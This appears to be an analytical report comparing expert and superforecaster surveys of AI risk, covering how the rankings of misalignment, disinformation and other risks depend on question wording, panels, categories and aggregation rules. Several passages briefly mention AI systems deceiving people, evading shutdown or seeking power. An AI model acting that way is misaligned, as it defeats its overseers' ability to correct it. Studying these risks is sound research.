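| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. The experts predicted faster change in both fields, so they were more accurate than superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology. For example, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

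These results don't show that the experts were right about extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Neither rule is much use for predicting an event that has never happened.

The benchmark results do count against low risk estimates that depend on slow progress. Suppose a superforecaster got to 0.4% like this:

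P(extinction) = P(very powerful AI by 2100) × P(extinction, given such AI) = 40% × 1% = 0.4%

If the benchmark results convinced this person that very powerful AI was certain by 2100, the estimate would rise to 1%, two and a half times the original figure but only a third of the experts' 3%. The rest of the gap concerns what powerful AI would do and whether people could stop it, and a mathematics test provides no evidence about either.

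Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that a group's median forecasts for five benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Three quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance of "extremely bad" outcomes from AI that outperforms people at everything. Their accuracy makes it harder to dismiss them as people who exaggerate everything about AI, but the benchmarks don't test whether such outcomes are likely.

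More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Looking for the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study to find out why the two sides disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts in relevant fields who were concerned about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

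The participants searched together for "cruxes", meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. The answer to a good crux must be uncertain and must matter to the person's opinion about the long run. If a sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.12% to 5% after seeing an AI system evade shutdown outside a laboratory, but gives that event a 1-in-1,000 chance, the question probably won't change their estimate.

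Such questions are hard to find because the two sides expect much the same in the near future. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed in their forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators. Both groups could see their forecasts confirmed for years and still disagree about 2100.

They therefore seem to differ partly in how they think about AI in general. This fits the 2025 survey in which some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent.

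### The expert panel in 2026

Since the summer of 2025, the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Asking the same people the same questions again shows whether they have changed their minds, which most risk surveys can't show.

Organisers can misread their own questions, as the institute did early on. It asked panel members what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI's development. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expected share is not a probability, just as a party that expects 23% of the vote doesn't have a 23% chance of winning. After readers objected, the institute corrected both its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

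Forecasts from spring 2026 partly reverse the earlier pattern. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster give about an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, experts expect it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047. To count as AGI, a system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on nearly all non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

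The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the 80% chance that it does by one half gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%. Comparing 2050 with the 2047 date in the 2023 survey doesn't show that expectations have barely moved, because the panels, definitions and questions all differ.

Superforecasters have also moved towards the experts. In 2025 and again in 2026, the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a 10-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap roughly halved in nine months, whereas debate had hardly changed anyone's views in the tournament. New AI systems may have changed people's views more than arguments did, though this question was about importance rather than danger.

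Even these forecasts soon became dated. The institute asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Experts forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

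Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel answered questions about catastrophe, which here means that more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for catastrophes related to AI:

| Experts' estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

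In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. In the later periods, the risk differs by a factor of five between these scenarios. Two experts could therefore agree on every number in the table but give very different overall estimates, because one expects slow progress and the other expects rapid progress.

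The threshold of harm affects the estimates even more. The panel also gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause a smaller event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If the event happens at all, they gave a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. This is close to the Delphi panel's estimates for single risks, where the top level of harm also began at $100 billion. The LEAP experts gave at most a 1% chance to the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030.

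Superforecasters put the smaller event at 70%, higher than experts did, so they don't rate every AI risk as unlikely. Panel members most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into imposing protections before that happened. Knowledge of how AI works may not help much with this prediction, because it is about politics.

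The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models.

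## Where the rankings agree and what explains their differences

Every ranked list in these surveys of AI risks has some form of false information in its top five, and no top five includes misalignment by name. The surveys used different panels, lists of risks and questions, so these two results are harder to interpret than they first appear.

### The five lists side by side

The table groups the risks from five lists under nine headings. The Delphi study has two columns because its panel answered two questions. A number is the risk's rank. "Listed" means the risk is on an unranked list. "Below 5" means respondents could choose the risk but it missed the top five. "Not offered" means the survey had no such item. A question mark means the published results don't mention the risk and the full set of options isn't public, so the panel may have ranked it low or never seen it.

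| Heading | G7, 2023 | OECD, 2024 (unordered) | UN Pulse Check, 2024 (of 14) | AI researchers, 2023 (of 11) | Delphi, 2025: severity (of 24) | Delphi, 2025: top concerns (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 1 | Listed | 1 | 1, 2 | 5 | 3, 4 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | ? | Listed | 2, 4 | 3= | 3 | 1 |
| Misalignment or loss of control | ? | Listed | 13 | 7, 10 | Below 5 | Below 5 |
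| Concentration of power | ? | Listed | 3 | Not offered | 4 | 2 |
| Inequality and jobs | ? | Listed | 12 | 5 | Below 5 | Below 5 |
| Privacy and surveillance | 3 | Listed | 6 | 3= | Below 5 | Below 5 |
| Bias | 4 | ? | 5 | Below 5 | Below 5 | Below 5 |
| Intellectual property | 2 | ? | 10 | Not offered | Not offered | Not offered |
| Environment | ? | ? | 11 | Not offered | Below 5 | Below 5 |

After first place, the G7 ranking follows the order in which Canada's privacy commissioner mentioned the risks. Each survey item appears once, under its closest heading, and some matches are debatable. For instance, the researchers' item on authoritarian rulers appears under the surveillance heading but is also about concentrated power. The Delphi study's "dangerous capabilities" has no row because it covers both weapons and misalignment.

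### What is stable and what moves

Disinformation's ranking is less stable than it first appears, because the headings don't quite mean the same thing in the Delphi study. According to MIT, the third-place category is called "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", so an expert who mainly feared mass surveillance would have voted for it too. The category ranked fifth for severity covers only errors that AI systems spread by accident.

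Disinformation also ranks higher when experts are asked what worries them than when they are asked about catastrophe. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the chance of a catastrophe from false information falls from 12.8% to 7% if people take reasonable precautions, while five other risks stay above 10%. Experts seem to agree that false information will be a widespread problem, but fewer of them expect it to be among the worst disasters.

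The rankings of weapons and cyberattacks are about as stable. The highest-placed item in that category is in the top three of every ordered expert list. Concentration of power came second, third or fourth wherever a panel ranked an item for it. Neither category was among the G7's published concerns, but that may reflect the form's focus on generative AI more than the seven governments' views.

The G7 ranked copyright second, but it came tenth in the UN poll, and the other surveys that ranked risks didn't ask about it. Creators were pressing governments on the subject in 2023. The ranking of environmental harm varied even more. It came 11th of 14 in the UN poll but tied for first when the Delphi panel rated the chance of a catastrophe assuming precautions were taken.

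### Misalignment across the columns

In the misalignment row, the G7 entry is a question mark and the OECD entry is unranked. The OECD's version of this risk is broad enough to include biased hiring software. The nearest equivalent in the UN poll ranked 13th of 14, and the AI researchers ranked their two misalignment items seventh and tenth of 11.

In the Delphi study, misalignment was not in the top five on either measure. PPC Land reports that 18% of the experts named it among their three greatest concerns. That figure is less reliable than the study's own, because PPC Land ranks fraud first while Saeri and colleagues rank weapons and cyberattacks first. If the 18% is right, about ten more of the 272 experts would have had to name misalignment for it to reach fifth place.

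The ordered expert lists agree more about misalignment than the range from seventh to 13th suggests, since all of them put it behind disinformation and weapons. But the result depends on what counts as misalignment. Dangerous capabilities, a category whose definition includes harm from misaligned systems, came first for severity in the Delphi study. Depending on whether they counted that category as misalignment, someone could use the same answers to report either that experts consider alignment the most serious problem in AI or that it isn't in the top five.

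### Six possible causes

Two surveys by different bodies usually differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference affected the rankings. The best evidence comes from panels that answered two versions of the same question. The table ranks the six possible causes by the strength of the evidence that each changes the order of the risks.

| Cause | Best evidence | Largest known shift | Strength of evidence |
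|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Delphi panel: severity and top concerns | Overreliance, from 20th to 8th of 24 | Strong |
| Time horizon | World Economic Forum panel: two years and ten years | Harms from AI, from 30th to 5th of 33 | Strong, but from one survey and for AI as a whole |
| Assumed safeguards | Delphi panel: two scenarios | Environmental harm, from fourth at best to joint first for catastrophe | Fairly strong, with wide margins of error |
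| Panel | UN poll, split by region and gender | Three places of 14 | Good for region and gender, where effects are small; mixed otherwise |
| Date | Repeated surveys of global risks | AI entering the top ten in Europe and North America | Weak |
| Taxonomy | Definitions and experts' comments | Unknown | Weak, because nobody has tested it |

The Delphi result for overreliance is imperfect evidence that rankings depend on the question asked, because the two questions went to partly different experts and used different rules for combining the answers. The UN's survey of global risks also supports this conclusion, since inaction on climate change ranked first for importance and last for lack of preparedness.

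The Forum's comparison best isolates the effect of the time horizon, but it doesn't show that a longer horizon always moves misalignment up the ranking. The AI researchers were looking 30 years ahead and still ranked misalignment below deepfakes, manipulation and inequality.

**Safeguards.** According to PPC Land, the experts gave environmental harm a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, about the same as misalignment. With precautions, their estimates fell to 12% for environmental harm and 9% for misalignment. They apparently thought that reasonable efforts would reduce the risk from misaligned AI more than the risk from data centres' energy use. A panel that implicitly assumes such efforts will therefore rank misalignment lower than one that doesn't, even if the two panels agree about the technology.

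**The panel.** The United Nations published average ratings for different groups, which makes it possible to measure how far the order depends on who answers. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orders of the same n items:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between an item's places in the two rankings. A result of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Between respondents from the Western group of countries and everyone else, the squared differences for the 14 harms add up to 32, so ρ is 0.93. Between men and women they add up to 52, so ρ is 0.89. No harm moves by more than three places in either comparison.

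By comparison, overreliance moved 12 places when one panel answered a different question, which suggests that the question affects the ranking more than region or gender does. But the UN recruited all its respondents through related networks, so other kinds of panel might give a different order. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction differed by a factor of about eight, while their estimates for nuclear war differed least. Because the gap varied so much between risks, the two groups could rank the risks differently.

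The misalignment row shows no steady rise from the earliest survey to the latest, so there is no sign that advances in AI are pushing misalignment up the lists. But three surveys that differ in so many other ways can't rule out an effect of the date.

The respondents had also allowed for some progress in AI. In the UN poll, 74% expected technical change in AI to speed up over the next 18 months and 89% expected faster adoption, yet loss of control ranked near the bottom. PPC Land quotes a Delphi panellist who thought it conservative to expect that by 2030 AI would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours.

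New evidence about how AI behaves could matter more than speed. The UN's May 2024 poll listed deceptive behaviour by AI agents as an example of unintended autonomous actions. Two years later, UN News (2026) quoted Yoshua Bengio on the "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour". The respondents might rate unintended autonomous actions higher today, but nobody has polled them again.

There is better evidence that beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect estimates of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the same experts gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid case, they attributed about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Suppose an expert accepts both figures and considers only those two cases. If seeing new models led them to raise their probability of rapid progress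 from 30% to 60%, their overall estimate would rise from 4.4% to 6.8%, even though they hadn't changed their mind about how dangerous AI would be in either case.

Broad categories have an advantage in the Delphi study's taxonomy. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, notes that if a risk could cause several types of harm, experts were to rate it by the most severe. A category that combines two dangers should therefore score at least as high as either would alone. In an invented example, an expert gives AI-assisted weapons a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and cyberattacks a 12% chance, and considers them independent. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.90 × 0.88, or about 21%, so a category combining them would compete for first place. If they were listed separately, both would rank below false information.

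The opposite happens to loss of control, which Delphi experts described under at least five headings. Giving it its own heading would probably raise its rank, but by an unknown amount. Saeri and colleagues accept that their groupings may hide important distinctions. They kept 24 categories because a finer list would have overburdened people already answering three rounds of questions. None of the five exercises tested the effect of the headings directly by giving different lists to random halves of a panel.

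### Real disagreement or different questions?

These causes suggest that the rankings may differ either because experts disagree about AI or because experts largely agree but were asked different questions. A government has to decide whom to believe in the first case and which question it wants answered in the second. The two explanations also predict different results.

| Comparison | Prediction if experts really disagree | Prediction if they were asked different things | Result so far |
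|---|---|---|---|
| One panel answers two questions | Similar order | Different order | Different order |
| Different groups answer one question | Different order | Similar order | Similar for region and gender; experts and superforecasters far apart on extinction |
| Members of one panel answer one question | Answers far apart | Answers close together | Close on typical harm, far apart on catastrophe |
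| People explain their reasons to each other | The gap remains | The gap narrows | Hardly any change in the 2022 tournament |

The first two rows mostly support the second explanation. Much of the reordering of familiar harms, such as overreliance or environmental damage, happens even when the panel stays the same, so the UN and Delphi lists could differ as much as they do even if the same people had answered both surveys.

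The last two rows are harder to explain that way. Saeri and colleagues found that most experts' severity scores were close to "substantial", the middle level of harm, but experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks such as misalignment.

Two experts on the Delphi panel disagreed sharply about misalignment, even though they had the same definition, period and scenarios. One didn't think AI tools were "so advanced that they can create their own goals yet", and doubted that companies would release any that were. The other wrote that even with precautions, "severe value-misalignment remains probable", because the models are so complex and developers build them so quickly. Rewording the question would not resolve this disagreement, but the release of a system that can create its own goals would settle the part about what companies will do.

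Some of the apparent disagreement about catastrophe comes from how the questions were worded. Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave AI catastrophes by 2030 a probability of between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the Delphi figures, but Saeri and colleagues point out that one tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed about 800 million people. The panels also differed, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey is better evidence, because a single panel gave very different estimates for a small and a very large disaster.

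For misalignment, both explanations are partly right. Whether it ranks first, seventh or 13th depends heavily on the question and on which category includes it. But informed people also disagree about whether the chance of a catastrophe is nearer 1% or 50%, and changing the survey form will not remove that disagreement.

### The same questions for every panel

A small experiment could distinguish between the explanations better than any comparison of existing surveys. The organisers could ask both the UN's experts and the Delphi panel to answer both forms. Half of each group would start with the UN form and half with the Delphi form, since the first might influence answers to the second. The wording of both forms is public, including the Delphi question, which MIT FutureTech gives as "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur".

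If both panels ranked misalignment near the bottom on the UN form and higher on the Delphi form, the forms would explain the difference. If each panel ranked it about the same on both forms but the panels disagreed, the experts' opinions would explain it. The exchange wouldn't show which feature of a form was responsible, because the forms differ in the list, the horizon and the question.

Finding that out requires a larger study:

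1. Every panel gets one list with the same definitions. Misalignment, loss of control and misuse of dangerous capabilities are separate items, and copyright and the environment are included.
2. The panels are government officials, the OECD's expert group, the UN's networks, published AI researchers and superforecasters.
3. A computer randomly assigns each person a horizon of two or ten years, a scenario with or without new safeguards, and a question about either concern or the probability of a stated level of harm. That makes eight versions.
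4. A random half of each panel sees loss of control as its own item, and the other half sees it merged with dangerous capabilities.
5. Each person rates a random eight or so of the risks, which keeps the form short, and then picks three top concerns from the full list.
6. Some of the respondents answer the same version again every year.

For each risk, the researchers could then split a score into parts:

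score = average for the risk + effect of the panel + effect of the version + effect of the two combined + the individual's own difference

Large version effects would mean the published rankings differ mainly because their questions differed. Large panel effects would mean it matters whom a government asks. If individual differences were largest, the experts within each panel would disagree too much for its average to describe them well. Repeating the survey yearly would show the effect of the date, which the present surveys can't show. Saeri and colleagues also recommend asking experts repeatedly as AI develops.

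The study could be useful with two groups of 200 people. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of the difference between the groups' averages would be about 0.12. In the UN poll, damage to information integrity scored about 1.1 points higher than unintended autonomous actions, so a change half that size would be easy to detect. Information integrity and armed conflict were only about 0.1 points apart, which is too close for a study of this size to rank them reliably.

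Government officials would need a different form. The organisers could ask many officials in each government for their personal opinion and, separately, for the government's position. If officials privately worried about loss of control but left it out of the government's position, that would suggest the G7 list described what governments were ready to negotiate about rather than what their staff feared.

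Any large differences remaining between people who answered the same version would be good subjects for another adversarial collaboration. The 2023 collaboration brought together people with opposing overall views, but a new one could pair people who disagree about one specific step, such as whether AI systems will develop harmful goals or whether companies will release systems that do.

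## How the method of combining answers changes the order

Even if every panel answered the same form, the organisers would still have to choose an aggregation rule to combine the answers into one result. The choice matters most for risks that divide experts, such as misalignment, which a few consider very dangerous but many do not.

### Three averages of the same answers

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that each of two risks causes a catastrophe. For misalignment, two say 50% and eight say 1%. For disinformation, all ten say 5%.

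The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by ten:

misalignment: (2 × 50% + 8 × 1%) / 10 = 10.8%

disinformation: (10 × 5%) / 10 = 5%

The median is the middle estimate. For ten people, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth estimates when ranked by size. The median is 1% for misalignment and 5% for disinformation.

The geometric mean of odds takes a few more steps to calculate. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

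1. Convert each estimate into odds. An estimate of 50% becomes 50/50, or 1, and an estimate of 1% becomes 1/99, or about 0.0101.
2. Multiply the ten odds and take the tenth root: (1² × 0.0101⁸)^(1/10) ≈ 0.0253.
3. Convert the result back into a probability: 0.0253 / 1.0253 ≈ 2.5%.

The result for disinformation is still 5% because all ten estimates are the same. The last column of the table shows how many experts would have to estimate 50%, with the rest estimating 1%, for misalignment to rank first.

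| Rule | Misalignment | Disinformation | Ranked first | Experts at 50% needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.8% | 5% | Misalignment | 1 of 10 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.5% | 5% | Disinformation | 4 of 10 |
| Median | 1% | 5% | Disinformation | 5 of 10 |

Counting experts can produce either order, depending on the cut-off. Ten experts gave disinformation an estimate of at least 5% and two gave misalignment one that high, but with a cut-off of 10%, misalignment leads by two experts to none. The method also affects the order in the UN poll. The published order, which seems to follow the average ratings, has inaccurate information in critical fields eighth and companies' use of AI that harms customers ninth. The two would swap places if ranked by the share of experts who were concerned or very concerned, which was 58% for inaccurate information and 61% for companies' harmful use of AI.

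The mean and median can differ widely in real surveys too. When AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment, the mean was 16.2% and the median 5%. Saeri and colleagues report means for the Delphi study. Their mean of about 17% for misalignment could occur with a median anywhere from 0% to about 34%. If more than half the panel had answered above 34%, the mean would be above 17%. Anyone can calculate the actual median from the public data.

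### When each average is defensible

The mean suits a government that considers each expert equally likely to be right. In the example, it would see a 20% chance that the correct figure is 50% and an 80% chance that it is 1%, which gives 10.8% overall. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $108 billion for misalignment and $50 billion for disinformation. A government needs these figures to decide how much to spend on prevention, and they would be wrong if it left out two experts merely because they were outnumbered.

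The drawback of the mean is that one person can change it a lot. If one of the two worried experts entered 100% instead of 50%, the mean would rise from 10.8% to 15.8%. That expert might have new evidence, but might have misread the form or wanted to attract attention to the subject.

The median is much harder to distort. It would stay at 1% even if both worried experts entered 99%. It is a good choice if the organisers suspect mistakes or exaggeration, or only want to describe a typical expert, but not if the minority knows something the majority doesn't. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with AI safety research. On a panel like that, the best-informed answers might have no effect on the median.

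Organisers could instead give some experts more weight in the mean. Doubling the weight of the two worried experts raises the result for misalignment to 17.3%, and halving their weight lowers it to 6.4%. Misalignment stays ahead of disinformation in both cases, so the weights matter less here than the decision to use a mean. The experts would probably also disagree about who deserves more weight.

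The argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same answer whether the organisers combine the estimates before or after experts update on new evidence. Suppose a laboratory result triples every expert's odds for misalignment. The combined odds also triple, and the combined probability rises from 2.5% to 7.1%. The ordinary mean gives two different answers, because tripling the odds of the old mean gives 26.6%, but averaging the ten updated estimates gives 17.4%.

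However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to differences between small probabilities. If the eight unworried experts said 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean would fall only from 10.8% to 10.0%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 2.5% to 0.06%. A single answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero. People are also bad at judging such small probabilities, as the experiment with college graduates suggests.

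Organisers could choose the rule that would have given the best forecasts on questions with known answers. That would be reasonable for forecasting AI benchmark results, but the same rule may not be the best one for a disaster that has never happened.

### Splitting and merging categories

In a vote, a subject can lose first place because the organisers divided it between two headings, much as two similar candidates can split the vote in an election. The Delphi panel's top concerns are a good example. Each expert could choose up to three risks, and weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. Disinformation and influence got 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality, in which personalised misinformation leaves people without shared facts, got 21.6%. If the two had been one item, its share would have been

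22.1% + 21.6% − the share of experts who chose both

The merged item would get 22.1% if everyone who chose loss of consensus reality also chose disinformation, and 43.7% if nobody chose both. It would rank above weapons and cyberattacks unless more than 16.9% of the panel chose both, which is over three quarters of those who chose loss of consensus reality. If the two choices were unrelated, about 4.8% would have chosen both, and the merged item would get 38.9%.

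This ignores the fact that experts who chose both items would have a choice left over after the merger, which they might use to choose weapons and cyberattacks. Even if they all did, the merged item would still come first as long as fewer than about 8.4% of the panel had chosen both.

The same calculation is less reliable for misalignment and dangerous capabilities. Dangerous capabilities got 21.6%, and misalignment got 18% if the figure in PPC Land is right, so a merged item would have between 21.6% and 39.6%. It would exceed 26.8% unless about seven in ten or more of the people who chose misalignment also chose dangerous capabilities. The overlap may well be large, because someone who fears an AI takeover has a reason to choose both. But even if half of those who chose misalignment chose both, the merged item would have 30.6%, before accounting for how they would use the choice that merging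 frees up. Misalignment could therefore move from outside the top five to being part of the panel's most common concern without any expert becoming more worried about it.

One could just as easily merge dangerous capabilities with weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The merged item would have at least 26.8% and stay first, and misalignment would keep its place. The weapons category is already very broad, covering both national programmes for autonomous weapons and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. If the organisers had split it into weapons and cyberattacks, and the votes had divided evenly, each would have had 13.4%, far below the top five.

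Separate ratings are less vulnerable to vote splitting, because an expert can give high scores to both categories when a subject is divided in two. However, separate ratings favour broad categories.

### How certain is a rank?

Ranks can make tiny differences look as large as big ones. In the Delphi study, the 95% confidence intervals for the chance of catastrophe all overlap between 16.9% and 18.1% for the five risks with the highest mean severity. A true figure of 17.5% for every one of them would fit all five intervals. That doesn't prove that the five are equal, because two intervals can overlap even if the difference between the risks is real. A better test compares each gap with its own margin of error. If h₁ and h₂ are half the widths of the two intervals, then

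margin of error for the gap ≈ √(h₁² + h₂²)

The table applies this to the gaps between dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and the other four risks.

| Compared with dangerous capabilities | Gap (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 0.5 | 7.8 |
| Power centralisation | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| Competitive dynamics | 4.9 | 6.8 |
| False information | 8.7 | 6.6 |

Only the last gap is larger than its margin, so the answers are fairly good evidence that this kind of panel considers dangerous capabilities more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe. They don't show which of the other three risks, if any, belongs below dangerous capabilities. The formula assumes that different experts rated each risk, but many rated several, so the true margins may be somewhat smaller.

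The vote on top concerns is similarly close. About 73 of the 272 experts chose weapons and cyberattacks, and about 64 chose power centralisation. If five of the first group had chosen power centralisation instead, the order would have reversed.

Organisers can report how uncertain a rank is by using a method called the bootstrap:

1. A computer draws 272 experts at random from the panel of 272. It can draw the same person more than once, so some people appear twice and others not at all.
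2. It ranks the risks using only the answers of the experts it drew.
3. It repeats this thousands of times.
4. For each risk, the organisers publish the range of places it took in 95% of the draws.

Saeri and colleagues used the bootstrap to calculate intervals around their probabilities, and other researchers could use the public data to do the same for ranks. A rank of "first to fourth" would be harder to turn into a headline than "first", but more accurate. The range would still reflect only chance variation in who was on the panel. If worried people were more likely to volunteer, every resample would contain the same bias.

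### Borda counts and Arrow's theorem

Some surveys ask experts to rank the items instead of scoring them. The usual way to combine these rankings is a Borda count. With three items, each expert's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. The item with the most points ranks first.

In the first round of their European study, Ojanen and colleagues added up the ranks each item had received and ordered the items by the totals, which is in effect a Borda count. Saeri and colleagues decided against asking for a full ranking because they expected the lower places in a ranking of 24 risks to be mostly noise, and because experts who tested the survey found it artificial to rank anything beyond the top few.

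A Borda count uses only the order of the items, so it leaves out how far apart they are. An expert who gives misalignment 50% and disinformation 5% adds the same one-place difference as an expert who gives them 5.1% and 5%.

The order of two risks can also depend on which other risks are on the list. Suppose six of ten experts consider disinformation worse than misalignment and four think the opposite. With only these two items, disinformation wins by six points to four. The organisers then add "power-seeking AI", a form of misalignment, and everyone ranks it directly below misalignment.

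| | Disinformation | Misalignment | Power-seeking AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from six experts | 6 × 2 = 12 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 0 |
| Points from four experts | 0 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Total | 12 | 14 | 4 |

Misalignment now ranks first, although six of the ten experts still consider disinformation worse. Splitting a subject into separate items can lose it votes when experts name their top concerns, but can raise its rank in a Borda count.

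The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. If there are at least three items, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone ranks one item above another, the group does too.
- The group's order of two items depends only on how individuals order those two.
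- There is no one person whose ranking always becomes the group's, whatever the others think.

The Borda count breaks the second condition, as the example shows. Deciding each pair of items by majority vote meets all three conditions but doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose one expert ranks misalignment first, then disinformation, then weapons, a second ranks disinformation, weapons, misalignment, and a third ranks weapons, misalignment, disinformation. Two of the three put misalignment above disinformation, two put disinformation above weapons, and two put weapons above misalignment, so no risk can be ranked first.

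Under Arrow's theorem, any rule for combining rankings must fail for some combination of individual rankings, but it may still work well for a particular panel of experts. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that all rankings of AI risks are arbitrary. If experts mostly agree, a Borda count and majority votes will often give the same order.

The theorem also applies only to methods that use each person's ranking and nothing else. Most of the AI surveys collected scores or probabilities, which contain more information. When organisers rank risks by mean probability, the order of two risks depends only on the estimates for those two, and no single expert decides the result. But organisers have to assume that a number means the same thing whoever gives it. That is reasonable for the probability of a clearly defined event, but much less so for a word like "concerned", which one person may use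 for mild unease and another for dread. The Delphi estimates fall in between, because experts gave probabilities but interpreted "catastrophe" differently.

### Multiplying likelihood by impact

Many companies and public bodies rank risks with a risk matrix, a grid with levels of likelihood on one axis and levels of impact on the other. Some multiply the two levels to get a single score. The UN probably did this with the two seven-point ratings in its survey of global risks.

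In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that such grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. An invented example shows how this happens when scores are multiplied. It uses the Delphi study's levels of financial loss for impact. On its likelihood scale, a 2 means a probability between 1% and 10%, and a 5 means more than 70%.

| Invented risk | Probability | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
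|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty advice from chatbots | 90% (level 5) | $50 million (level 3) | 15 | $45 million |
| Misaligned AI crashes the banking system | 5% (level 2) | $200 billion (level 5) | 10 | $10 billion |

Faulty advice gets the higher score, although its expected loss is more than 200 times smaller. The product of the levels isn't proportional to expected harm, because the impact level, like the Delphi severity score, rises by only one when the loss grows about a hundredfold.

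A grid that doesn't multiply probability by loss can also put risks in the wrong order near its boundaries. Suppose each side has two levels, divided at a 50% probability and a $50 billion loss. A risk with a 55% chance of costing $55 billion is high on both sides and is rated high. A risk with a 45% chance of costing $95 billion is high on only one side and is rated medium, although its expected loss is larger, at about $43 billion compared with $30 billion. The OECD's filter for importance and actionability also used cut-offs, so an item just below one could drop out while a very similar item stayed in.

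Cox showed that a risk matrix can rank risks worse than a random ordering would if the most damaging risks are also the least likely. This is a serious objection to using a matrix for AI risks, because lists of them often have that pattern. Deepfakes are common and most do limited damage, while a disaster caused by misaligned AI may be unlikely but enormous.

Organisers can avoid the boundaries between cells by plotting the estimates themselves. MIT does this on one of its web pages, where it plots the 24 Delphi risks by expected severity and likelihood of significant harm. But experts didn't rate likelihood separately. Both figures seem to come from the same 100 points that each expert divided among the levels of harm, so a risk that is high on one axis will usually be high on the other.

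Multiplying scores can also hide how few people gave them. *Expert Survey* (2025), which ranks research areas in AI reliability and security, multiplies importance by tractability, each rated out of five. One area scored 4.75 × 4.25 = 20.19, just ahead of the oversight of AI agents at 19.70. The first score came from four people and the second from nine. If one of the four had rated importance one point lower, the first area would have scored 19.13 and ranked below the oversight of AI agents.

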